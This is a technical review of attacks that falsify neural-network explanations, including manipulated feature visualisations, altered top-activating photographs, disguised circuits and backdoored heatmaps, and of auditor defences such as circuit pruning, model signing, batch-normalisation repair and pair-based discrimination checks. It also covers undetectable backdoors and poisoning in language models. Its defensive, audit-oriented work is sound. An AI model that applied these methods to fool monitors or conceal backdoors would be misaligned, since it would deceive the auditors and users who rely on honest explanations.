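The researchers tested the check on two networks. In the first, a ResNet-50, they made visualisations of the "wolf spider" output unit show a Dalmatian. The network's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%, and the unit still separated photographs of wolf spiders from other photographs almost perfectly. The second network was CLIP, which learns to match images with text. The researchers had built a weapon detector on it, and they made the visualisation of a feature for assault rifles, a weighted combination of units that responds to them, show a gentoo penguin.

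They then listed the 100 test photographs that activated each feature most, before and after the manipulation. To compare the lists they used the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of photographs on both lists by the number on at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. The rifle feature had a similarity of 0.84, so about 91 of the 100 photographs stayed on the list. The wolf spider unit had a similarity of 0.56, so 72 stayed.

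The photographs also contradicted the false visualisations. No penguin appeared in the rifle feature's list, although the test images included 40 extra photographs of gentoo penguins. The wolf spider unit's list included one Dalmatian, but it ranked first, so an auditor who looked only at the top photograph would have taken it as confirmation of the false visualisation. It may have appeared because the manipulation has to change the unit's response close to the target image, which was also a photograph of a Dalmatian. A similar photograph could easily fall inside the altered region.

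The number of photographs therefore matters. On other networks, the manipulation sometimes changed the top nine photographs substantially, but those further down the list often still showed the original concept. In the study described above, participants who saw a single photograph chose correctly only 73% of the time, even with networks that had not been manipulated.

The Jaccard figure is a poor measure of whether the photographs' subject has changed, because it counts only identical photographs as matches. An earlier version of *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* reported a similarity of 0.30 for the "cat" unit of a small network trained on CIFAR-10, yet the top four photographs still showed the same kind of thing. If hundreds of cat pictures activate a unit about equally, tiny changes in the weights change which ones rank highest without changing what the unit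 detects. This may also explain part of the drop for wolf spiders. The test set has only 50 photographs of each class, so at least half of the top 100 showed something else even before the manipulation.

### Judging a match without the original network

An auditor who receives only the manipulated network cannot calculate the Jaccard similarity, because there is no earlier list to compare against. The auditor can only judge whether the photographs and the visualisation match, which is easy when one shows rifles and the other a penguin, but hard when they show two breeds of dog.

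An image-and-text network could make the judgement less subjective. The researchers used a version of CLIP to score how well visualisations fitted different labels. Before the manipulation, the wolf spider unit's visualisations scored 0.29 for "wolf spider" and 0.23 for "Dalmatian". Afterwards they scored 0.23 and 0.31. The researchers repeated the attack on ten other output units, again with a Dalmatian as the target. In every case the average score was higher for the unit's own label before the manipulation and higher for "Dalmatian" after it.

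An auditor could use the same scores to check whether a unit's visualisation fits some other label better than the most common label among the unit's top photographs. But the auditor would not know to try "Dalmatian" and would have to compare many labels, including ones similar to the correct label. Even in an unmanipulated network, a visualisation of a tiger shark might well score higher for "great white shark".

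Some unmanipulated units respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. A visualisation of such a unit may show one of these while most of the top photographs show another. The auditor can test for this by making several visualisations and viewing more photographs, but there are no published figures on how often unmanipulated units fail the check.

The photographs have to include whatever the unit really detects. If an auditor's collection contained no weapons, the rifle feature's list would contain only the other images that activated it most, and the comparison would mean little. The researchers list the need for labelled test data as a limitation.

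The auditor also has to check the manipulated unit. The attack on the wolf spider unit left the visualisations of ten other output units almost unchanged. If a developer has manipulated one of a network's 1,000 output units, an auditor who inspects 50 at random has a 5% chance of picking that one.

### When the developer changes the photographs too

The check exposes Gradient Slingshots because the attack preserves responses to real photographs. The researchers took particular care to preserve the relevant responses. For CLIP, they included 200 photographs of assault rifles and 200 of gentoo penguins in this part of the training. A developer with different priorities could let the top-activating photographs change.

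In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained AlexNet, an older image network, to change the top-activating images of all the units in a layer. One attack suppressed the photographs that had ranked highest, and others, often of different subjects, took their place. Another attack promoted photographs of goldfish, which then made up some or all of the top ten for many units. Both attacks reduced the network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

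The attack left most of each unit's behaviour unchanged. The researchers ranked a large set of photographs by activation before and after the attack and calculated Kendall's $\tau$ between the two rankings, which is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. The average after the goldfish attack was 0.654, so about 83% of pairs kept their order. A list of top examples can change completely without much effect on this figure. If the top 10 of 1,000 photographs drop to the bottom and nothing else moves, $\tau$ falls only from 1 to 0.96.

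An auditor should therefore also look at photographs from further down the ranking, such as the top 1%, 5% and 10% of activations, which would show more of what the unit normally does than the ten highest. Checking only the top examples in a new set of photographs is not enough, because when Nanfack and colleagues suppressed the old top examples in the training set, the top examples in a separate set changed in a similar way. Earlier layers were harder to manipulate. A measure of how much the subject matter of the top photographs had changed averaged 0.04 in the first layer and 0.25 in the fifth.

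These attacks left synthetic visualisations largely unchanged. In one example, a unit's visualisation still suggested that it detected cats, although most of its top photographs were of goldfish. Comparing the two would have revealed a conflict, as it does with Gradient Slingshots, but here the visualisation was more accurate. An auditor therefore can't assume that the photographs are right whenever the two disagree. The researchers caution that this doesn't show that synthetic visualisations are more robust, because they hadn't tried to manipulate the visualisations.

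They also used the method to hide bias. They retrained the network so that men and women activated each of 200 units related to people more equally. The top 30 photographs for one unit became almost twice as balanced by gender. The network's decisions hardly changed. Among photographs of baseball players, the gap between the shares of men and women that the network recognised correctly was 76.9 percentage points before the attack and 73.1 after it. A visualisation may not expose this manipulation, since a synthetic image need not show gender clearly. An auditor with gender labels could find the gap by comparing recognition rates, but the researchers assume that the auditor has no such labels.

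*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) describes ProxPulse, an attack that changes both a unit's visualisation and the photographs that activate it most strongly. The attack raises the unit's response to all inputs close to chosen target images. On the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, it replaced the top photographs and the visualisations of most units, while accuracy fell from 56.5% to 56.0%. On two newer networks, both the photographs and the visualisations came to look somewhat like the target images. An auditor who compares the two could therefore find that they match even though both are false explanations of the unit.

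In this version of the attack, the researchers manipulated the whole layer at once, so nearly all its units ended up with the same visualisation. This is an obvious sign of manipulation, because an unmanipulated layer contains many different visualisations. A developer who needed to disguise only one unit could avoid leaving this sign.

The units in the fourth layer had changed so much that their new top photographs may have described them correctly. The average $\tau$ there was −0.276, so only about 36% of pairs of photographs kept their order. In the fifth layer it was 0.746, so about 87% kept their order and the units still behaved much as before. If the fourth-layer photographs were accurate, the mistake would be to conclude from them that the network no longer did what the old units had done. It classified photographs nearly as well as before, so it must have been doing the same thing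 in some other way.

*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* raises this objection to ProxPulse and compares the two attacks on the wolf spider unit. ProxPulse cut the ResNet-50's accuracy to 69.0% with one setting and 58.5% with another, and neither setting moved the visualisations noticeably closer to the Dalmatian. These are poor results, but they come from the designers of a competing attack and concern a single output unit, whereas Nanfack and colleagues had manipulated hidden layers. The comparison gives some reason to think that a developer will find it hard to give one labelled unit a specific false identity in both kinds of evidence without losing much accuracy, but it does not rule this out.

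### Checking the circuit behind a unit

When the photographs and the visualisation are both suspect, an auditor can examine how the network computes the unit's response. A circuit is the part of a network that does most of this work. Nanfack and colleagues found circuits by scoring each kernel, a small grid of weights that connects a map in one layer to a map in the next. For a unit with activation $a$, a kernel's score is the average over its weights $w$ of

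$$\left| w \,\frac{\partial a}{\partial w} \right| .$$

Multiplying a weight by the activation's slope with respect to that weight roughly estimates how much the activation would change if the weight were zero. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a slope of 4 contributes 2. The method keeps the kernels with the highest scores and switches off the rest.

ProxPulse left circuits largely intact. For one unit in AlexNet's fifth layer, at least half of the most important channels in each earlier layer were the same before and after the attack. Across ten randomly chosen units from that layer, kernel rankings also stayed strongly correlated with the originals.

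The most useful result for an auditor was that pruning the network almost eliminated the false patterns. When the researchers kept only 30% of the weights behind the unit in the fifth layer, the visualisation again looked much like the original. They saw a similar effect for a unit in the fourth layer. The attack probably relies on many small changes that contribute little to the unit's response to real photographs, so pruning removes them.

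An auditor could visualise a unit in the full network and again in its circuit, then investigate further if the two images differ sharply. This check does not require the original network. The evidence for it consists mainly of illustrated examples, and pruning can also change the visualisation of a unit that has not been manipulated. The auditor would need to know how much pruning normally changes visualisations before treating a difference as suspicious.

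ProxPulse did not target circuits, so its failure to change them is only weak evidence about what an adaptive attacker could do. Nanfack and colleagues therefore designed another attack, CircuitBreaker, which lowers the scores of the most important kernels while largely preserving the unit's behaviour and visualisation. When they attacked one unit at a time, the new ranking of kernels correlated only weakly with the old one, except in the unit's own layer, and the network's accuracy barely changed. An auditor who drew the circuit would have seen a plausible but different account of how the unit worked.

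Attacking many circuits together was harder. When the attack targeted 30 units at once, the rank correlation stayed at around 0.6 and accuracy fell to 55.8%. One of the two circuits the researchers illustrate hardly changed. Examining many circuits therefore seems safer than examining one, although a developer may need to hide only one.

The paper describes CircuitBreaker as able to manipulate visualisations, top photographs and circuits, but its experiments preserved the visualisation of the unit whose circuit they attacked. They do not show a unit whose false visualisation, false photographs and false circuit all support one another, and nobody seems to have built one. The researchers leave defences to later work.

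### Running the visualisation again

An auditor can also vary the visualisation procedure, because a manipulation designed for one procedure may fail under another. In the one-number example, starting at 5 instead of 0 leads to the genuine peak at 10. The table lists the variations that *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* reports, followed by some that appear to be untested.

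| Variation | Result |
|---|---|
| New random noise of the usual kind | The false image persisted over 100 runs on ResNet-50 |
| A different optimiser, a limit on step sizes and random transformations, all together | The manipulation survived on four larger networks |
| MACO | The manipulation survived over 100 runs on a transformer |
| Random transformations alone, on a small CIFAR-10 network | The original concept returned |
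| Starting from photographs or from noise with a different average | Apparently untested |
| Optimising pixels after the developer has prepared for wave patterns, or the reverse | Apparently untested |
| VITAL or Feature Accentuation | Apparently untested |

Repeating the usual procedure with a new random seed gives almost no protection, because manipulated visualisations can also be consistent across runs. The unmanipulated wolf spider visualisations had an average similarity of 0.53 to the Dalmatian photograph. The manipulated ones averaged 0.69 with a standard deviation of only 0.02, so hardly any of the 100 runs can have returned to the original image.

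Random transformations, such as small rotations, can move the optimisation off the prepared route. In the earlier version of the paper, they restored the cat in the small CIFAR-10 network, but adding a different optimiser and a limit on step sizes, as visualisation software often does, made the results worse. On a network for handwritten digits, each precaution removed the false image, but only the change of optimiser brought the result slightly closer to the original visualisation. Removing a false image is therefore easier than recovering the true one, but an auditor who saw the false image disappear would still know that something was wrong.

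The later version used all three precautions on the larger networks, and the manipulation still worked. It assumes that the attacker knows the auditor's starting noise and optimisation method, which makes the test closer to one against an adaptive attacker. Its success was uneven. On the transformer, the attack was meant to make the "broccoli" unit show sea lions. The ordinary visualisations scored 0.29 for the false label and 0.25 for the true one, but by most measures they were no closer to the target photograph than before the attack.

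Switching to MACO did not help on that transformer either. Like the ordinary method, MACO builds images from waves, so it searches part of the space the developer has already prepared. A method that starts from a different point or represents images differently would be a stronger test.

A slight change to the starting noise is unlikely to avoid the manipulation. In the attacks on the larger networks, the manipulation worked even though nearly a third of the values in a typical starting image lay outside the range the researchers had prepared. The auditor would have to start much further outside that range.

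Photographs are attractive starting points because a developer who wants to preserve ordinary predictions must leave the unit's responses to photographs mostly unchanged. An auditor could draw them at random from a private collection so that the developer could not prepare for particular ones. Preparing for all photographs would probably reduce accuracy. Even with the usual starting noise, putting more weight on the manipulation reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.1% to 71.5%, while the similarity to the Dalmatian rose only from 0.69 to 0.72. Preparing for all photographs may be easier with larger networks, since the attack generally worked better on networks with more weights.

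After a few optimisation steps, however, the image no longer resembles a photograph, and the developer can again shape the unit's response. Starting from a photograph may then give no more protection than it did against silent units. Visualisations from many photographs are better evidence than repeated runs from the usual noise if they agree with one another and with examples from across the unit's range of activations. No one will know how much better until the procedure is tested on a network manipulated to withstand it.

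## Inspecting and repairing the model itself

An auditor who has the model's file can examine the model directly instead of relying on its explanations. The auditor can look for parts that do not belong, establish where the file came from, or compare it with an earlier version. A user who suspects a hidden manipulation can also try to disable it without finding it first.

### Looking for added parts

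Structural inspection compares the layers, layer sizes and connections listed in a model's file with the architecture the developer claims to have used. A standard Inception-V1, for example, has no component that selects which of two signals reaches an output unit, so a fooling circuit that does this would stand out. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* describes such additions as easy to detect by inspecting the architecture. This is a judgement rather than a measured detection rate, and the paper itself proposes an attack that leaves the architecture unchanged.

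The list of layers can still look normal when the network contains an extra component. Two networks that run side by side can be written as one wider network, in which each layer has the weight matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} W_1 & 0 \\ 0 & W_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The file then shows a single layer with more units than expected. An auditor should therefore check the layer sizes against the published architecture and look for groups of units with no connections between them. Neither sign is conclusive, because some architectures deliberately divide a layer into separate groups, and developers often set small weights to zero to save computation. An architecture the developer designed may also have no published version to check against.

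Structural inspection also requires access to the model file. The disguised models built by Slack and colleagues contain a detector that would be obvious to anyone who could open that file, but an auditor who can only submit queries cannot see it.

The check misses any manipulation made by fine-tuning, which changes existing weights but not the architecture. Gradient Slingshots, ProxPulse and the retrained networks of Heo and colleagues would all pass it.

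### Signatures and provenance records

A digital signature on a model shows who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since. It relies on a hash, a short value computed from a file's contents. With SHA-256, a common 256-bit hash, changing one weight produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

A model usually consists of several files, including its weights and configuration. In the method described by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, the publisher and the recipient proceed as follows:

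1. The publisher computes a hash of every file and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key and stores the signature separately, so the model's files stay as they were.
3. The recipient uses the matching public key to check the signature, and decides whether to trust the identity behind it.
4. The recipient hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. A single mismatch makes the check fail.

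Signing one manifest is safer than signing each file separately. With separate signatures, someone could combine genuine weights with a genuine configuration file from an older version, and both signatures would still be valid.

The private key is a weak point because anyone who steals it can sign anything. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys by issuing a certificate that is valid for only a few minutes and tied to the signer's login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a public log also records each signing, so a rogue employee cannot quietly release a model in the company's name. This safeguard works only if someone at the company reads the log.

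Adoption of model signing began in 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the signing software in April. The chip maker NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models, that signs each model under the uploader's identity and displays the result. Users who rely on that display are trusting Kaggle, but they can also download the signature and check it independently.

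Signing a model does not protect against a dishonest publisher. If a lender fine-tunes a model to give misleading heatmaps and then signs it, every hash matches and the signature is valid. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists model and dataset poisoning among the attacks that signing helps to prevent, but this can only apply to changes made after somebody has signed the model or data. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible because an insider could alter a model between training and release, whereas NVIDIA signs its models just before publication.

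A provenance record states that a publisher made a model by a given process from given data and earlier models. The record's signature proves who made the statement, not that it is true. CoSAI expects consumers to stop trusting publishers caught making false claims, but consumers need some other way to detect those claims. Its guidance defines three levels of maturity. The first covers basic file integrity, the second adds signatures that link a model to the ones it came from, and the third adds structured records of how developers built the model and automatic rules for accepting it. In September 2025 the recommended software did not yet support signed provenance records, though its developers planned to add support.

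A hash mainly helps an auditor by identifying the model they examined. If the lender later hands over a file with a different hash, it is not the same model. The different hash does not show that anything is wrong, because fine-tuning changes it, and so does quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. A matching hash also does not show that the lender's service uses that file. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that Sigstore signs stored files and does not cover a model's outputs.

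### Comparing the model with a trusted earlier version

Many developers fine-tune a public model for their own purpose. If an auditor can obtain the original model and confirm from its signature that it is genuine, they can look for changes in the fine-tuned model that the developer's declared purpose does not explain.

The simplest comparison uses the weights. Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag, in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, a 2024 paper from the German research centre DFKI, compared 36 networks containing backdoors with the originals. One of their two measures was the Spearman correlation. The other was centred kernel alignment. If $X$ and $Y$ are matrices describing the same layer in the two networks, with the mean of each column subtracted, it is

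$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Identical layers score 1. So does a layer whose values have all doubled, because the measure ignores overall scale.

In ordinary networks, the backdoors changed every layer only slightly. Kadir and colleagues warn that even a negligible change in some parameters may be enough to encode an attack, so high similarity to the original network does not show that a model is safe. Their evidence also does not establish that low similarity indicates an attack, because they report no comparison with networks fine-tuned for legitimate purposes.

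Comparing explanations has a similar weakness when the manipulation needs a trigger. In one such attack, the mean squared error between the Grad-CAM heatmaps of the altered and original networks was only 0.01 on clean images, but 0.33 on images with the trigger. An auditor without the trigger would see only the smaller error.

A manipulation of feature visualisations doesn't need a trigger, but the attacker can train the network to pass a comparison of activations. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* found that between 0.1% and 10% of a large dataset was usually enough to preserve a layer's responses to real images. Comparing responses to the noise from which visualisation starts would be a better check, since the attack must change those responses. But ordinary fine-tuning doesn't constrain them, so it may also change them a lot.

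A drop in accuracy can reveal the Gradient Slingshots attack in small networks. In a test on sixteen CIFAR-10 networks of different sizes, the attack lowered accuracy by 30 to 51 percentage points in the narrowest networks, but by only 2 to 5 points in the widest. Ordinary fine-tuning could easily cause a 2-point drop.

To find out how much change is normal, the auditor again needs several honest reference networks, made here by fine-tuning copies of the original for the same declared purpose. If the auditor makes ten and flags any model that has changed more than all of them, an honest model has a 1 in 11 chance of being flagged, because each of the eleven is equally likely to have changed most. Reducing that chance to 1% would take 99 copies.

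As with the fidelity measure of Hahnemann and colleagues, the auditor also has to trust the original, and a signature cannot supply that trust.

### Removing the parameters a backdoor uses

Kadir and colleagues also propose a repair that needs no retraining and no knowledge of the trigger. It targets three backdoors that Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger designed for image networks. A small square in the picture triggers all three. "Simple fooling" is a prediction-preserving attack, "red herring" is a dual attack, and "full disguise" is an explanation-preserving attack.

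The repair concerns batch normalisation, a step that follows each convolutional layer in many image networks and keeps activations on a steady scale. A convolutional layer produces a stack of maps called channels. For an activation $z$ in one channel, batch normalisation computes

$$z_{\text{out}} = \gamma\,\frac{z - \hat\mu}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta .$$

Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are a mean and variance stored during training, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training also sets $\gamma$, which stretches the result, and $\beta$, which shifts it. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in β-smoothing.)

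Kadir and colleagues suspected that the backdoors depended on the batch normalisation parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$. A strongly negative $\beta$, for instance, could keep a channel inactive until a trigger produces an unusually high activation. The network's other weights stayed close to their original values when an attack could alter $\gamma$ and $\beta$, but changed more when the researchers froze these parameters or removed batch normalisation before attacking.

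Their replacement, channel-wise feature normalisation, is

$$z_{\text{out}} = \frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the batch of images that the network is currently processing. The user swaps this in after every convolutional layer, both for predictions and for explanations. The learned stretch and shift disappear, and so do the stored mean and variance.

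Across the three types of attack, attack success fell by about 99% and explanation error by 91%. Explanation error is the mean squared error between the heatmap and the one from the original, unattacked network. The table gives the figures for CIFAR-10. Relevance-CAM is related to Grad-CAM.

| Attack | Heatmap method | Explanation error, before and after repair | Attack success, before and after repair | Accuracy on triggered images after repair |
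|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fooling | Gradient | 0.13, 0.03 | – | 73% |
| Simple fooling | Grad-CAM | 0.33, 0.05 | – | 85% |
| Simple fooling | Relevance-CAM | 0.28, 0.02 | – | 86% |
| Red herring | Gradient | 0.21, 0.03 | 100%, 4% | 75% |
| Red herring | Grad-CAM | 0.35, 0.04 | 100%, 1% | 84% |
| Red herring | Relevance-CAM | 0.30, 0.02 | 100%, 1% | 85% |
| Full disguise | Gradient | 0.01, 0.03 | 100%, 3% | 41% |
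| Full disguise | Grad-CAM | 0.02, 0.03 | 100%, 0% | 83% |
| Full disguise | Relevance-CAM | 0.01, 0.02 | 100%, 1% | 89% |

Each headline figure effectively covers only two of the attacks. Simple fooling has no success rate because it is not meant to change the prediction. Full disguise is not meant to change the heatmap, so there was almost no explanation error to remove, and the repair slightly increased it.

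The repair also worked less well in some settings. Kadir and colleagues built a second version of each attack around structural dissimilarity, which compares local patterns in two images instead of single pixels. By that measure, the repair reduced the error from simple fooling by 56% for Grad-CAM, 69% for Relevance-CAM and 18% for plain gradients. On a dataset of German traffic signs, full disguise built around plain gradients still succeeded on 57% of triggered images after the repair. The researchers attribute the weaker results for gradients to that explanation method's instability.

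They compared the repair with networks trained using softplus units, against which the attacks still succeeded. This training differs slightly from the β-smoothing of Dombrowski and colleagues, which uses softplus only for the heatmap.

Removing $\gamma$ and $\beta$ may not be what disables the backdoor, because the repair also replaces the stored mean and variance. Suppose a channel normally averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and a trigger raises its average to 8. With the stored values, the triggered activations lie 6 standard deviations above the mean. If every image in the batch has the trigger, the batch's own mean is 8, so normalisation centres the triggered activations on zero. If only one image in 32 has it, that image's activations still lie about 4 standard deviations above the batch's mean. Kadir and colleagues report results for triggered and clean images separately, but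 not for mixed batches, which a hospital would be more likely to encounter. They found that attack success stayed very low even with one image at a time, though the repair worked best with batches of more than five.

Their tests of an attacker who knows about the repair are limited. In one, the attacker altered only weights outside batch normalisation. In another, the attacker fine-tuned the network with the replacement already in place. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91% to about 12% in both cases, and the researchers conclude that an ordinary accuracy test would expose the attack. They tested nine networks for each strategy, and the low accuracy may partly reflect how they adapted an existing network. A developer who trains a network from the start has more freedom. In the same paper, the attacks on predictions succeeded 100% of the time against networks without batch normalisation,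 and 86–100% of the time when its learned parameters were frozen. The repair has nothing to remove from such networks, and the researchers leave defending them to future work.

Other repairs have similar problems. Fine-pruning removes units that clean data rarely activate and then briefly retrains the network. In principle, it would delete the silent units that Geirhos and colleagues used to control visualisations. But *Expose Before You Defend* (2024) cites findings that fine-pruning greatly reduces accuracy when clean data are scarce and fails against adaptive attacks.

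Repair is more useful to someone who will run the model than to someone who is judging it. A hospital can deploy the repaired network and read its heatmaps. If an auditor repairs a copy of a lender's model, the explanations describe that copy rather than the model the lender still uses on its customers.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find by querying the model. For some simple kinds of network, no efficient test can find it even by examining all the weights and training data. Both results assume that certain standard cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended this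 kind of result to a large class of deep networks. The proofs concern backdoors that affect a model's outputs, so they do not show that the explanation-altering backdoors above are undetectable. They do mean that an auditor cannot expect a general test to clear every honest model and catch every backdoor.

Defenders can try to remove backdoors without looking for them, but the 2022 paper found limits to the obvious methods. Some of its backdoors survive further training by gradient descent. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large a change triggers it.

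*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) describes a more rigorous approach, which replaces each question to the model with several random ones. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function with no constant term, so that $f(x) = f(a) + f(x - a)$ for any $a$. To check the model's answer at $x$, a user can pick $a$ at random, query the model at $a$ and at $x - a$, and add the results. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs and each query looks like a random draw from ordinary data, the sum is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating this with many values of $a$ and taking the median makes an error very unlikely. An attacker could defeat smoothing by choosing $x$ and corrupting every answer near it, but cannot predict where these random queries will fall.

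This method does not examine the weights. Its guarantee holds regardless of how the attacker built the model, but only if the true relationship between inputs and labels is close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. A loan-scoring rule might meet this condition, but there is no comparable reason to think that recognising a dog in a photograph does. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work in real systems. As with other repairs, the cleaned answers no longer describe the deployed model.

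The attacker's means of access also matter. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The network must then learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore cannot keep the rule secret by making it too hard for the defender to learn, because the network would also fail to learn it.

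Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the rule depended on a single secret position in the text, but both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem.

The theorem is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that one exists, and it requires the defender to have labelled examples of triggers. An organisation that has caught an outsider poisoning its training data may have such examples, but an auditor facing a dishonest developer usually will not. The theorem also does not cover a developer who can set the weights directly or choose the random numbers used in training.

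## Verifying that a reported explanation came from the deployed model

Many owners keep their model on their own servers and give customers or auditors only a decision and an explanation. A bank that does this may have computed the explanation from a different model, or from data it selected to get a convenient answer. A valid signature on the model file does not rule this out, because it does not show which file the bank's service runs. An auditor can look for contradictions and statistical irregularities in what the bank reports, or ask for a cryptographic proof with each explanation.

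### Why it takes two explanations to expose a lie

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a service that explains its own decisions to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and invents another reason. They divide a model's features into legitimate ones, which it may use, and discriminatory ones, whose use its owner wants to hide. A rejected customer can check that the explanation describes their own application and fits the decision, but not whether the stated reason leads to the same decision for everyone else.

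A dishonest owner can explain a substitute model that uses only legitimate features and gives the customer the same answer as the deployed model. Such a substitute always exists because it has to match only one decision, so no single explanation can expose the owner. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that half of all possible yes-or-no models on the legitimate features would give the same answer.

Comparing the explanations given to two people can reveal that an explanation does not describe the deployed model. Suppose two loan applicants each earn £30,000 and owe £5,000, but one is 62 and the other is 45. The lender secretly rejects people over 60 who earn less than £40,000. It tells the older applicant that it rejects anyone earning less than £40,000, and tells the younger one that it approves anyone owing less than £10,000. Each explanation is consistent with the decision that applicant received.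 If the applicants share their explanations and decisions, they will see that the younger one's approval contradicts the first rule and the older one's rejection contradicts the second.

Le Merrer and Trédan define an incoherent pair as two inputs with the same legitimate features but different decisions. They prove that every model that uses discriminatory features has at least one such pair and that a model that ignores those features has none. In theory, a check for such pairs therefore never raises a false alarm. In practice, the two applicants have to match on every legitimate feature the lender uses, and customers rarely have a full list. An honest lender could also give conflicting decisions if it updated its model between the two applications.

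The argument works only if the explanations state a rule for all cases. A LIME score of −0.4 for income describes the decision for one applicant, so comparing two applicants' scores would not prove that the lender had lied. The two decisions would still show that age mattered, because comparing matched applicants is the traditional test for discrimination and does not depend on explanations.

To find out how many pairs an auditor would need, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German Credit and treated four of its 24 features as discriminatory. They took 50 applicants from outside the training data, replaced one or all of these features with another applicant's values, and counted how often the decision changed. If a share $p$ of pairs conflict, an auditor who tries $n$ independent pairs finds no conflict with probability $(1-p)^n$. The table gives the conflict rates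 and the number of pairs calculated from this formula.

| Features replaced | Pairs that conflict | Pairs needed for a 99% chance of finding a conflict | Pairs needed for a 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Foreign worker | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

Le Merrer and Trédan report that 99% confidence requires between 160 and 2,555 pairs. Their counts match the 99.9% column, with the figures for employment and age apparently swapped, so 99% confidence requires about a third fewer pairs than they state. However, conflict rates varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 3.13 percentage points for all four features together, so some networks would need many more pairs than the average suggests. Setting one of the features to a random value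 instead produced conflicts in 8.09% of cases, but the service may recognise such artificial applications.

An auditor needs to check fewer pairs to find stronger discrimination. Suppose that, among applicants with the same legitimate features, a lender approves a share $b$ of one group and $\alpha b$ of the other, and never approves someone in the second group whom it would have rejected in the first. The share of conflicting pairs is then $b(1-\alpha)$. Under a US guideline, a selection process is suspect if $\alpha$ is below 0.8. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $b = 0.6$, 12% of pairs conflict, so an auditor would need 37 pairs for a 99% chance of finding a conflict.

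Even 37 pairs are too many for a customer with one application, and a service can block users who send many queries. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that customers pool their results. Finding no conflict does not prove that the lender is honest. In the published version of their paper (2020), they leave aside features that stand in for discriminatory ones. If a lender uses postcode as a substitute for ethnicity, for example, two applicants from the same postcode get the same decision whatever their ethnicity, and the check finds no conflict.

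### Comparing a substitute model's errors by group

An owner may give the auditor a simple model, such as a short list of rules, that supposedly reproduces the real model's decisions, instead of explaining each decision separately. *Fairwashing* (2019) showed that an owner can search for a rule list that agrees with most of the real decisions but looks fairer. Testing the substitute on new customers may not expose the manipulation. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) that such substitutes can also justify unfair decisions about people outside the group for which the owner built them.

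A substitute that looks fairer than the real model is not necessarily dishonest. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. An honest substitute might copy 90% of approvals and 90% of rejections correctly in both groups. A dishonest one might make its errors in opposite directions, turning down more men and approving more women:

| Substitute | Approved men | Approved women | Gap | Agreement with the lender |
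|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 54 of the lender's 60, plus 4 others | 36 of the lender's 40, plus 6 others | 16 points | 90% |
| Dishonest | 48 of the lender's 60, plus 2 others | 38 of the lender's 40, plus 12 others | 0 points | 86% |

The honest substitute shrinks the gap from 20 points to 16 because it is imperfect. Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues prove in *Washing The Unwashable* that such shrinkage is unavoidable except in trivial cases. If a substitute approves a share $T$ of the lender's approvals and a share $F$ of its rejections in both groups, the gap is multiplied by $T - F$, here 0.8. An auditor who treated every reduction in the gap as fraud would therefore accuse honest owners. Overall agreement also separates the two substitutes poorly, since it differs by only 4 points.

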